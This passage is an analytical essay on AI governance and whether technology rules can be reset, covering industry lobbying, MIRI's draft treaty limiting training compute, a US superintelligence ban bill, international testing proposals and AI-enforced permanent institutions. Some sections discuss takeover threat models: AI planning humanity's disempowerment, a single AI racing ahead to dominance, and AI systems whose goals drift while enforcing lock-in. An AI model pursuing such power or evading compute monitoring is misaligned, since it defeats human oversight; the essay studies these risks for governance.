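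Slowing the industry down would not necessarily help. Suppose policymakers need to see 100 million people use a product before they know how to regulate it, but the industry can block any rule once it has 80 million users. Policymakers would then learn too late, whether the product took two years or ten to reach 100 million users. They would need to learn from fewer users or limit the political power the industry gains as it grows.

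Callander adds that politics can lock in a technical approach as well as a weak rule. The first firms in a market are also the first to have lobbyists and allies. If a newcomer threatens them with a different technology, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers expect this and stay close to the early firms' approach. For example, if the leading companies all train very large models, a new company that wants to combine many small ones may build a single large model instead because it expects the official safety tests to assume one.

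This adds a source of feedback to those that Arthur and Pierson described. Lock-in from learning has some benefit, because people become better at using the technology they chose. Callander sees no such benefit in lock-in from lobbying and calls it a "pure inefficiency".

He suggests two ways to improve policymakers' chances. One is to give an agency clear authority over AI early, before companies can seek out the regulator they prefer. An agency has some protection from political pressure, though the industry may capture it. The other is to shape the market so that no company has every source of political power. For example, the firms with the most money could be different from those with the most jobs and the most popular products. Rival companies might then lobby against each other and reveal what they know about the risks.

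Callander's chapter is a theoretical sketch, and his main example of the danger is the cryptocurrency industry, which he says became the largest political donor in the 2024 American elections. The evidence from AI is mixed. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024 after much of the industry opposed it, but signed a less strict one, SB 53, a year later. The University of Turku reports criticism that rich technology companies could take control of how European AI standards are written, which is the kind of process Callander worries about.

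Still, regulators had not clearly lost the race by the end of 2026. The 99–1 Senate vote was a heavy defeat for companies that wanted to block state laws. The industry is also divided, as Callander hoped it would be. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while other companies opposed it, and AI companies and investors have funded rival political groups.

### Rules, data centres and market position

Lock-in of a rule differs from lock-in of the industry it governs. A government may be able to repeal its AI law easily but still find it very hard to limit companies that have built data centres, signed long electricity contracts and made their products part of other people's work.

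A company that has spent 10 million dollars complying with a rule loses at most the value of that work if the rule disappears. If it expects to earn 10 billion dollars from a data centre, a new rule that closed the centre could cost it a thousand times as much. The company will usually fight much harder to stop the new rule than to keep the old one.

Ownership is also concentrated. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with support from banks, investors and government agencies. The American government wants these companies to succeed because it regards AI as a source of military strength.

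But expensive infrastructure does not always obstruct regulation. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors would have only a few companies to visit. If a government limited the training of new models, the owners could still run existing ones on the same chips and would lose only part of their investment. The leading companies' position is not secure either. Smith reports that technology shares lost 2.5 trillion dollars in the days after the November 2026 elections. If the result caused much of that fall, investors must think that politics can still do the industry considerable harm.

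Jedlička also argues that people's responses to a technology, such as organising against it, can change its course. A growing industry may therefore create opponents as well as allies, which is a fair objection to any account in which companies simply become stronger each year.

Infrastructure and market position look like greater obstacles to later regulation than existing rules do. Governments have changed AI rules within months, and most of the reversals so far reduced what companies have to do. That fits the view that business interests are stronger than any attachment to the rules, though the missing European standards were also a real problem.

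The difference is clearest in countries that buy AI from abroad. A government whose hospitals and tax offices run on a foreign company's models could repeal its own AI law much more easily than it could replace those models. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied national AI strategies and 35 speeches and other public statements by African governments and the African Union. They found that the governments discussed near-term harms such as disinformation but paid little attention to dependence on foreign technology, which they warn is building up now. They did not measure how hard it would be to change suppliers.

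## What path dependence implies for strong AI governance

The historical case against a reset concludes that the world cannot have strong AI governance if it cannot restart its technology rules, but this follows only if strong governance requires a restart. The main proposals are detailed enough to check whether it does. Their texts show which existing rules would have to be removed, what governments could add without removing any, and who would have to agree.

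### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes AI far more capable than humans would threaten human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to postpone such systems, possibly for decades, until people can build them safely. Like an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), it borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

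The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* adds a ban on post-training, the further training of a finished model, above 10^23 operations. These limits are strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted maximum. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers start at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's maximum.

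To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, since these let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

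The treaty would partly exempt incumbents. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but a newcomer could not train an equally capable one if that took more than 10^24 operations.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The council could amend the treaty by consensus. If each of the two governments independently had a 95% chance of accepting an amendment, it would pass about 90% of the time, compared with 36% if 20 governments each had a veto. But other members would have to accept amendments they had no vote on or leave with a year's notice, and those that left would have to disable their large chip clusters or hand them over.

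### A ban in one country

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, is a national version of the same idea. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

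Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

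Congress could pass nearly all of this as an addition to existing law, because the United States has no general federal law on AI to replace. It would not need any other government's consent either. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and President Trump could veto this one.

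The definition could create a bigger problem for the sponsors. The new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, and some models already on sale arguably match human performance across a broad range of tasks. If regulators or courts read the definition broadly, companies could lose products that people use every day. The companies would then have strong reasons to fight the bill to protect their investments, rather than out of any attachment to old rules.

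A ban in one country might also gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill would therefore make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The September 2026 call for control of frontier models gained signatories quickly. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries four days after the call was published. By mid-October, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) put the number at more than 30.

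The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland calls for mandatory testing before release and for companies to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also calls for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. A possible new institution would set standards, help with verification and call states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

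None of this requires governments to repeal anything. But the demand for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, and only legislators can make testing mandatory. Signatories with large markets could ban the sale of untested models, but a ban on sales would not cover a model that an American company trains and uses only internally. Strong governance has to be able to limit or stop development, so the call falls short of it.

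Some of the leaders behind the call want to go further. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. So far the new measures have been voluntary. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in a declaration in Paris on 9 November to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to alert one another to serious incidents.

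MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that, in an earlier appeal, more than 200 prominent figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. They too wanted to build on what already existed, in this case international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments.

### An agency on the nuclear model

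The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both called for an AI regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025, *Network architecture for global AI policy*). Such an agency would set standards and check that countries follow them. It might also control access to key materials, which for AI would mainly be advanced chips.

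Roberts and colleagues doubt that this could work. Nuclear policy has a fairly clear subject and depends on scarce physical materials, but AI affects almost every sector, and people disagree about what counts as harm. An agency for all of AI would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. Those companies would also have strong commercial reasons to try to influence it.

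These are good objections to an agency that covers hiring software, medical devices and autonomous weapons, but weaker ones to an agency that checks only the largest training runs. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier training does have a physical bottleneck, because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain.

An agency also needs rules to enforce. Roberts and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. An AI agency created before governments agree on rules could likewise have nothing important to inspect.

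### Where old rules get in the way

| Proposal | What it would replace | What it would add | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treaty to halt superintelligence** | Very little, though it conflicts with some existing law | Training limits, chip tracking, research restrictions | The United States and China first, then nearly every country that could train large models |
| **US ban** | Voluntary oversight of frontier models | A ban, a pause and a federal agency | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto |
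| **Finnish and Norwegian call** | Nothing | Testing, incident reports, perhaps an institution | Legislatures where companies build or sell models, and the states that join an institution |
| **Agency on the nuclear model** | Nothing | A founding treaty, standards and inspectors | Every state that it inspects |

Each of these proposals would leave most existing law in force, so none is a global reset. Courts could still apply product liability, privacy and discrimination law to AI. But the treaty to halt superintelligence would conflict with existing law in at least three areas.

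The easiest conflict to resolve is over inspections of private property. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses. A similar law could cover data centres, although companies would worry about losing trade secrets.

Research restrictions would be harder to reconcile with American law. The US government already keeps some nuclear research secret, but the Constitution protects much scientific publication as free speech, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. If courts struck down the restrictions, supporters would need a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The sceptics' argument is strong here, because an old rule that is extremely hard to change could block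 an important part of the treaty.

The use of force raises a similar problem. The draft lets members take "protective actions", which could include military force as a last resort, against any country that is trying to build superintelligence, even one that never joined the treaty. But the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a treaty cannot remove that protection from a country outside it. Even if the United States and China agreed, Russia, France or Britain could block an amendment to the Charter or veto a Council decision to approve force in a particular case.

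These conflicts might weaken the treaty, but they would not prevent the United States and China from making its central bargain, which is to limit large training runs and inspect each other's data centres. The two countries could do this without settling how to treat a third country that refused to join.

### Rivalry and verification

Roberts and colleagues distinguish obstacles caused by rivalry between states from those caused by dysfunctional institutions. Rivalry is hard to overcome because no world government can enforce a promise, so each state has to guess what the others will do. Path dependence mostly explains the institutional obstacles, such as bodies with overlapping tasks that are slow to adapt.

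Rivalry is a larger obstacle to limiting frontier AI than path dependence. Suppose a government gains 4 if both it and its rival halt, gets 0 if both keep racing, and loses 10 if it halts while the rival secretly continues. If it sees a 50% chance that the rival will cheat, halting is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so it keeps racing. If inspections reduce that chance to 10%, halting is worth 2.6, so it can agree to halt. Neither result depends on how old the existing rules are.

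But inspections will not get a government to halt if it expects to win. If it values the race at 5 instead of 0, it will refuse even when certain that its rival would comply. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, suggested to Zeff and colleagues that the American president thinks this way and cares only about beating China. Scher and colleagues concede that neither country was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

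One existing policy, the US restriction on exports of advanced chips to China, does make the rivalry worse. A Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council in 2023 that these controls undermined cooperation on AI. But the US government can lift them on its own. The treaty would also need export controls against countries that stayed outside it, so officials could use the existing system for that instead of abolishing it.

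The concentration of computing power makes an agreement easier in one respect, because two governments could limit about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of that capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. But Scher and colleagues expect the next developer to catch up within a couple of years if a US–Chinese halt were not enforced elsewhere.

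The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. The Dutch prime minister signed the September call, so the signatories have at least one way to influence the supply of hardware. Using it against the United States would be risky, though, because ASML depends on American components.

### One central body or many

Governments that want to add international AI rules still have to decide where to put them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to compare one central body with several separate ones.

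A central body can be powerful. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization rules. Separate bodies can work against each other. For decades the Montreal Protocol encouraged a switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Attending one body's meetings also costs less than attending several, which helps poorer countries and civil society groups.

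But large organisations are slow to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body may also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators left most legal obligations out of the Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later withdrew.

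The most serious risk that Cihon and colleagues identify is locking in a badly designed institution, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". A weak central body could take up attention and block better ones for years. They also warn that centralisation might solve the wrong problem if the real difficulty is conflict between powerful states.

Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen the regime complex, the existing set of overlapping institutions with no one in charge. If talks stall in one forum, governments can make progress in another. They suggest the G20 could ask the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which already does much of the technical work on AI policy, to provide shared evidence and standards. They cite climate policy as a precedent. After the Copenhagen summit failed in 2009, governments relied less on a single central agreement and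 also encouraged action by cities, companies and individual countries.

They acknowledge that members of such a system can shirk or break their promises, as existing AI agreements show. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put the policy tools into practice.

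Komaitis supports the September call's demand for testing but is wary of its proposed institution. He recommends a network of organisations modelled on the internet's, where separate bodies handle standards, names and addresses. Internet security also developed without a central authority after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988. Response teams appeared in many countries and industries, and in 1990 they set up a forum to share information.

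"Can the world restart its technology rules?" calls for many countries to have institutes that can test models and challenge companies' claims. These institutes would make governments less dependent on evidence from the companies they regulate. A researcher in Nairobi might also notice a problem with how a model handles a local language that an evaluator in California would miss. Shared methods would make tests in London and Nairobi comparable, and accreditation would show which institutes could safely handle frontier models.

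Kerry and colleagues make a similar case and also say that duplicated efforts work as experiments, some of which will succeed. But they concede that the internet's engineers had to add security and privacy protections later. Adding protections later is riskier if the first serious failure of an AI system could be irreversible.

Partial participation also achieves more in climate policy and internet security than it would in a halt to frontier AI. If countries responsible for 60% of the world's emissions halve theirs and the rest stay the same, global emissions fall by 30%. If countries with 60% of the world's computing power stop training frontier models, the others can still build the system the halt was meant to prevent. Network operators follow common standards because they want their networks to connect to each other, but an AI developer that ignores a safety test loses nothing unless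 a government or its customers penalise it.

Distributed institutes therefore seem well suited to testing models and investigating incidents, while a limit on training needs one set of rules that binds every country capable of exceeding the limit. The two designs are compatible. Cihon and colleagues suggest a central body could cover a narrow subject, such as large-scale computing power, and leave other AI issues to other bodies. Both designs would leave existing institutions in place, so the dispute between them has little to do with whether a restart is possible.

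### Whether adding rules takes too long

A supporter of radical change could reply that gradual additions will come too late. The Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections took nearly three decades to reach 140 countries. The START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation between only two governments.

AI may not allow that much time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for nine years, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 5 × 10^19, far below the level at which monitoring would begin under their treaty. Even if each such reduction took two years instead of one, the capability would take about 7 × 10^21 operations, still below that level. By then, inspectors who checked only large data centres could miss a dangerous project.

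The draft treaty also has this problem. It includes a possible path in stages, starting with a joint US–Chinese declaration, then confidential reports on major systems and advance notice of large training runs, and later binding limits. The sequence resembles earlier arms control, but Scher and colleagues warn that delay would make verification harder as chips spread and governments build secret facilities.

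This is a good objection to slow additions, but it does not favour a restart. Replacing most existing technology law would give negotiators far more to settle and more groups to satisfy. Adding a rule can also be quick. After Chernobyl, governments negotiated two conventions in four months. Governments can also add several rules at once. For example, they could start locating AI chips and developing tamper-resistant monitoring devices while they negotiate a limit.

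### Who gets to decide what is realistic

In July 2026, Emrys Schoemaker, who directs the Global Digital Governance Lab in Geneva, objected to what he calls the "politics of inevitability". By this he means that forecasts about AI can make the future look settled and leave governments to choose among the options that powerful states and companies offer them. He started from a scenario in which Europe fails to secure its own access to frontier AI and must choose between American protection, dependence on China and decline. He thinks less powerful countries face an even narrower choice.

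In July alone, countries saw several competing models of AI governance. The UN opened its Global Dialogue on 6 July. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body funded by AI companies. On 17 July Xi Jinping presented a Chinese-led organisation for cooperation on AI. The United States was also running Pax Silica, an alliance on chips and minerals that admits only politically aligned countries. A country with little money or expertise might conclude that it can only choose which of these to join.

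Schoemaker argues that a country could also pool resources with its neighbours. African governments set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025 and have announced a $60 billion fund, though most of the money has not yet been paid out. Uppsala University (2026) presents a memo proposing that mid-sized economies similarly combine their computing power, energy, data and skilled workers to build their own frontier models.

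The same objection applies to the claim that path dependence makes a restart unrealistic. A powerful government can use that claim to present its own refusal to restart as a fact of history. The objection also applies to the treaty to halt superintelligence, under which most countries would be asked to accept rules that the United States and China could change without them.

Schoemaker does not show that the alternatives would work. He accepts that pooling is difficult and depends partly on whether the leading developers keep their advantage. Pooling might also make a halt harder. If a group of mid-sized countries built competitive frontier models, the United States and China could no longer limit the technology largely on their own, and inspectors would have more sites to check. But those countries could use their greater bargaining power to demand a seat on the council. Shared institutes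 for testing models would give them expertise without adding another competitor.

### Which proposals survive

The historical argument refutes the case for a single worldwide code to replace existing AI law, but none of these proposals would create such a code. They face other obstacles, and some are much closer to adoption than others.

Mandatory testing and incident reporting are the easiest to achieve. A few legislatures with large markets could require both, and the EU and several American states already have related rules. Evaluators would need real access to the models, and governments would need penalties that companies take seriously. To cover models that companies use only internally, the places where developers train those models would have to pass the laws.

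An international agency could work if governments confined it to large training runs and agreed on limits for it to check. Without agreed limits, it could still collect incident reports and compare test methods, but that would not be strong governance.

The American ban depends on Congress and the president. Its sponsors would also have to define superintelligence narrowly enough that the ban covers future dangers but not products already in use, or persuade voters to give up some of those products. Even then, the ban would probably delay superintelligence by only months unless China and other countries with capable developers also stopped developing it.

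The treaty to halt superintelligence is the strongest proposal and the least likely to be adopted soon. The United States and China would both have to fear the technology more than they fear losing the race. Two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve the treaty, unless the president and Congress used another legal route. Other countries would need reasons to join, such as access to permitted AI and some say over the rules.

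Verification also has to remain possible, which is easiest while dangerous training needs thousands of chips in places inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of the work of improving AI, a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models, which would take more intrusive inspections. Leading companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, so a treaty signed today might need stricter controls than the 2025 draft contains.

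## When to make AI rules, and how permanent to make them

Any AI law or treaty governments adopt now will rest on guesses about systems nobody has built yet. If rules become harder to change as they age, one based on a wrong guess could last for decades. But if governments wait until they know more, the industry may have become strong enough to block new rules, as Callander fears. Governments therefore have to decide when to act and how hard their rules should be for later governments to undo.

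### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but know too little about its harms to decide how. By the time the harms are obvious, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI and quotes Collingridge on the first half: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

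Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list the features that he thought made correction difficult: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. By this reasoning, many small power stations are a safer choice than a few giant ones, even if their electricity costs more. Developers can change a frontier AI model within days, but the data centres behind it have most of the features Collingridge warned about.

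He also wanted interest groups to share power over such decisions, each with a veto. That fits badly with his own advice, because a group can veto the correction of a mistake as easily as the mistake itself.

The legal scholar Edward Parson thinks the dilemma is real but less severe than it sounds. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine may emit pollutants that chemists already understand, so regulators can act before the damage occurs. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to regulate because nobody could calculate the chance of a rare disaster. But a few competent organisations ran the plants and airlines, and everyone feared an accident, so regulators could require several layers of protection.

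Parson finds risks hardest to control when harm arises in a way nobody knew about, when it depends on how people choose to use the technology, or when one name covers many different activities. He gives AI as an example of the last problem. A rule aimed at "AI" in general may miss the dangerous uses and burden the harmless ones. According to Chesterman, Maas has a related worry about banning AI techniques and would focus on what systems can do. Large training runs look more like nuclear power, since a few companies carry them out at a few sites, but they don't inspire the same shared dread of an accident.

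### Act now, wait, or set an expiry date

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on the circumstances. A government is considering a rule for a new technology. There is some chance that the harm the rule guards against does not exist, which would make the rule wrong. After one period, everyone will find out whether the harm exists.

A wrong rule does 4 units of harm while it is in force, and removing it does another 6 because companies have adapted to it. If the rule is right but the government waits, the technology does 7 units of harm in the first period, and imposing the rule on an established industry does 3 more. A wrong rule with an expiry date lapses without further harm. But an expiry date on a right rule does 3 units of harm, because companies comply half-heartedly and supporters have to fight for renewal.

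If p is the chance that the rule is wrong, the expected costs are:

- Permanent rule now: p × (4 + 6) = 10p
- Wait: (1 − p) × (7 + 3) = 10(1 − p)
- Rule now with an expiry date: 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p

| Chance that the rule is wrong | Permanent rule | Wait | Rule with expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| **50%** | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| **80%** | 8 | 2 | 3.8 |

The permanent rule is best if the chance of error is below about 33%, the rule with an expiry date is best if it is between about 33% and 64%, and waiting is best if it is higher.

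This result depends on the cost of reversal. If removing a wrong rule cost 16 instead of 6, the permanent rule would cost 4 even at a 20% chance of error, and the expiry date would be better. If removal were free, the permanent rule would cost 4p, which is less than the expiry date's 3 + p for any p below 100%. An expiry date is therefore worth having only when a rule would be hard to repeal. Most AI rules so far have not been hard to repeal, although Loring and Ramsden (2026) recall that AI regulation had looked like "a one-way ratchet" only two years earlier.

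The harm done by waiting matters just as much. At an 80% chance of error, waiting is the best choice in the table. If waiting when the rule would have been right did harm of 30 instead of 10, the expected harm would rise to 6, and the expiry date would be better. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the costs of early safeguards only add up. If each failed system brings down two others, one failure leads to 32 more in the fifth round alone, whereas five safety checks cost five times as much as one. This describes AI in power grids better than AI in hiring, where one employer's bad software does not usually break another's.

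An expiry date can also end a good rule. Suppose opponents have a 20% chance of blocking its renewal, and its end would mean a loss of 20. The expiry date then adds 4 to the expected loss when the rule is good. If the rule has a 50% chance of being wrong, the overall expected loss with an expiry date rises from 3.5 to 5.5, which is worse than either alternative.

### Speed limits

The example assumes that everyone learns the truth after one period, whatever the government does. In practice a strict rule may stop people from learning, because they cannot observe the effects of a technology that nobody uses.

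In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish between learning about a technology by expanding it (learning by doing) and learning about it as time passes (learning by waiting). In their model, a company cannot undo an expansion, so learning by doing is dangerous, but waiting delays the benefits. The company may also know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the company's expansion in each period and is revised by the regulator as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might allow a million users this year, and ten million next year only if no serious harm appears.

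They prove that the right cap of this kind gives the best guaranteed result for society, whatever the company privately learns. A company that stays below the cap is being cautious because bad news may still come, and that caution also protects the public. They also prove that, for a technology with a finite number of levels, no other policy with this guarantee is time-consistent, meaning that under any other such policy the regulator could at some point do better by changing course.

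So a rule can be flexible and still credible if it changes only in response to evidence. But the model has one regulator and one company. A government whose companies are losing to a foreign rival might lift the cap for reasons unrelated to new evidence about harm.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies the pace of AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. A ceiling on risk can delay development, while a deadline allows the level of risk to vary. The paper also allows for safety research becoming more productive over time, which could make a later pause more valuable than an early one. If governments can sustain only one pause, that is a reason not to use it too soon.

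### Institutions that AI could enforce

The rules for crops, chemicals and nuclear inspections have lasted for decades. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They stress that their claim about institutions concerns what people could do, not what they probably will do.

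Their argument starts with how to preserve goals. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its drafters would have wanted. An AI system that understood the drafters' aims could give its judgement on new cases, and people could store exact copies of it in many places.

The institution would also need staff who keep to those goals. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and they grow old and hand over to people with different views. AI systems could do all the work instead, and the institution could occasionally restart the original system to check whether later versions had changed.

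Finally, the institution would have to survive rivals and natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution with unchallenged military and economic power could watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them, and could spread its resources so widely that no natural disaster would destroy it.

They are less sure about keeping AI systems' goals stable than about the rest. Humans seem to store their values in habits and intuitions that experience can change, and AI may be similar. One remedy they propose is a majority vote among copies of an AI. If five copies each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But the vote only reduces random errors, so it won't help if all five copies share a flaw from their training.

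The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He suggests that two countries could enforce a treaty by designing all their military and police AI to obey it. Each would have to verify the other's systems, probably by inferring their goals from their internal workings, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. Such a treaty could overcome the distrust that defeated the Baruch Plan, but it could also make it impossible for either country to back out.

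### Using short-term power to gain more

A government could gain permanent control in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive step could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

Longer terms alone are not enough, however. If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in every stage, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages and would eventually fall. If the risk halved with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of lasting forever would be about 81%. To have any chance of lasting forever, the government needs the risks across all stages to add up to a finite total, which resembles the condition for one option to take over in an urn model.

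MacAskill argues that history could settle into a lasting state, even though it has always been in flux and every empire that expected to last has fallen. He compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. He says past rulers lost control because they died, could not choose their successors' values, and faced inventions and invasions they had not expected. Advanced AI might remove each of these causes.

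The roulette wheel shows only that change can stop, so MacAskill's case depends on his explanation of why it would. The part about immortal dictators looks weak. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so immortality would not help them much unless AI also protected them from coups, revolts and wars.

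The economist Robin Hanson raised a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values still change. People can copy software for ever, but it "consistently rots". Hanson thinks lasting control would require one power with stable values to take over the world. The only scenario he finds in the book that might lead to this is a single AI system suddenly racing ahead of everyone else, which he doubts will happen.

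MacAskill partly answers this in a 2025 essay. An AI institution could restart its original version to check on its successors, which a nation cannot do with its founders. The essay also describes routes that need no single ruler, such as treaties enforced by AI, or weapons that make defence so easy that no country can conquer another.

Hanson's remark about software is harder to answer, because a perfect copy can still go wrong in a changed world. European judges had a similar problem when they applied a 1990 definition to gene-edited plants. An AI system from the founding period could give a ruling, but somebody would first have to describe the new world to it, and the description might affect the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and letting them discuss the case. An institution could also avoid the problem by halting new ideas and inventions,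 but it would fall behind any rival it did not control.

MacAskill's view that a dominant world power is "reasonably likely" after AGI is a judgement rather than a calculation. Permanent institutions would need AI with stable goals, protection by a dominant power or a treaty, and leaders who want permanence. If each condition had a 50% chance once the earlier ones held, the chance of all three would be about 12%, which would still be a large risk of a mistake that nobody could correct.

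Hanson also warns that central powers meant to prevent lock-in might cause it. He was writing about bodies that would limit competition between countries and cultures, but the point applies to a treaty that halts frontier AI. A council that controlled most of the world's advanced chips would have the kind of power it was supposed to keep others from getting.

### Laws that end unless somebody renews them

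In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a fixed term, perhaps 20 years, unless governments renew them. Because AI could speed up events, he suggests the term could also end after a set amount of computation. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

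MacAskill's best example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Governments set it up in 1964 under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969 and brought those into force in 1973. MacAskill says other countries were more willing to join the American-led project because the first terms were temporary. But Intelsat provided a service its members wanted, and a treaty that restrains its members might not survive as long a wait for a permanent agreement.

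Expiry dates are also common in national law. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that the US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force legislators to vote on the army in public and give opponents a chance to raise the alarm. In the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date the president or a single chamber could block a law's repeal. With an expiry date, either can end the law by refusing to renew it.

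Congress let a temporary ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, ten years after passing it, but in 2006 it renewed most of the expiring parts of the PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary law itself than on whether key legislators could accept the permanent policy that would return without it. Drafters can use this to encourage renewal. If a light rule on AI testing would be replaced by a stricter one when it expired, companies would have a motive to support renewing it.

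A temporary law can also have a permanent effect. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2014), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, imagine a city where 95% of restaurants allow smoking, partly because owners fear losing the customers they already have. When a two-year ban ends, the share might rise from zero to only 10% and stay there, because owners now have customers who prefer clean air. If it went back to 95%, the city would learn that the old pattern was not just an accident of history.

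Champaign, Illinois, provided a rough test when it banned smoking in bars in January 2007 and repealed the ban that May. Of the 50 bars in the study, 30 went back to allowing smoking and 20 did not. But a statewide ban was already coming, and some owners said they saw no point in switching twice.

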